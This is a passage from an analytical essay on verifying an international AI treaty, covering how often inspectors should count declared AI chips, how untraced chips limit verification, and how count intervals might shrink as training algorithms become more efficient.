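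According to the paper, return requests should add little to the normal replacement of chips, which was about 0.45% a year in a study of 1,056 chips. But that depends on how many chips the inspectorate requests. If small owners held 100,000 chips in total, requesting 300 every 24 days would recall 4.6% of them a year, about ten times the normal rate. Return requests are therefore better used as an occasional test of owners' video or remote reports.

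None of these intervals applies to chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips could be traced to an owning company. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million, or 1,000 significant quantities, would remain untraced. They expect tracking of known chips to keep working as the computing needed for a violation falls, but they don't expect the same of searches for hidden sites. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblowers and custody records more promising for finding small clusters than methods that look for large buildings.

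### The case for rare counts and the case for frequent ones

Rare, thorough counts are cheaper, cause fewer false alarms and give foreign inspectors fewer chances to see confidential work. These advantages could decide whether governments accept inspections at all. Baker found that nuclear negotiators were under pressure to protect state and commercial secrets and limit costs and disruption. All the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. A yearly count might be a more realistic start than permanent inspectors, provided the agreement allows more frequent counts later.

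Large declared stocks are another reason to count chips infrequently. Where stocks are so large that losing 1,000 chips is unimportant, inspectors could concentrate on detecting thefts of 10,000 or more, which requires smaller samples.

The argument for near-continuous counts starts from how short a prohibited training run can be. If a run takes a month, a yearly count would only record the violation long after it ended, and better algorithms may soon shorten such runs to days.

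Both positions follow from the same rule with different inputs. Baker's cost estimate assumed that a serious violation would need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. With 30 days for moving and installing and 35 days of delays, the rule gives a 360-day interval, almost exactly the yearly checks that his estimate implies. With 1,000 chips, Scher and colleagues' limit gives 24 days. So the disagreement is mainly about how much computing is dangerous, which depends on whether the agreement is meant to stop progress or only to keep one country from catching up. The cost of a count affects the interval much less.

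If governments need 65 days to resolve a dispute and respond, as the Iran agreement allowed, switching from monthly to daily counts would not stop a one-month run. Responding a day sooner helps as much as shortening the interval by a day, and it requires no extra inspections.

### Shortening the interval as algorithms improve

An agreement could start with a 24-day interval and reduce it as training becomes more efficient. For a theft of 1,000 chips, if training needs fall by a factor g each year, the longest interval after t years is:

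**interval = 30 + 29/g<sup>t</sup> − 35 days**

| Time since the agreement began | No improvement | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24 days | 24 days | 24 days |
| 6 months | 24 days | 12 days | 7 days |
| 12 months | 24 days | 5 days | None |
| 18 months | 24 days | Less than 1 day | None |

At the sixfold rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated for recent years, the schedule would work for less than a year. Research restrictions might slow the improvement, but inspectors could not be sure by how much.

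Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect inspection rules for AI to need continual revision because the technology changes every 6 to 24 months. Scher and colleagues provide for review conferences every three years, which would be too slow for adjusting the balance interval. Their procedure for emergency changes covers training limits and cluster sizes but not how often registers are due. It would be safer to shorten the interval automatically every six months unless the United States and China both agreed that algorithms had stopped improving. Neither country could then keep the old interval by withholding its consent.

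Shortening the other delays would give more lasting protection, because better algorithms reduce computing time but not the time needed to move and install chips. If governments could report, resolve and respond within 21 days instead of 35, a nine-day interval would bring the total to 30 days, the time allowed for moving and installing. The nine-day interval would then remain short enough however fast algorithms became, unless the thief had a ready site nearby.
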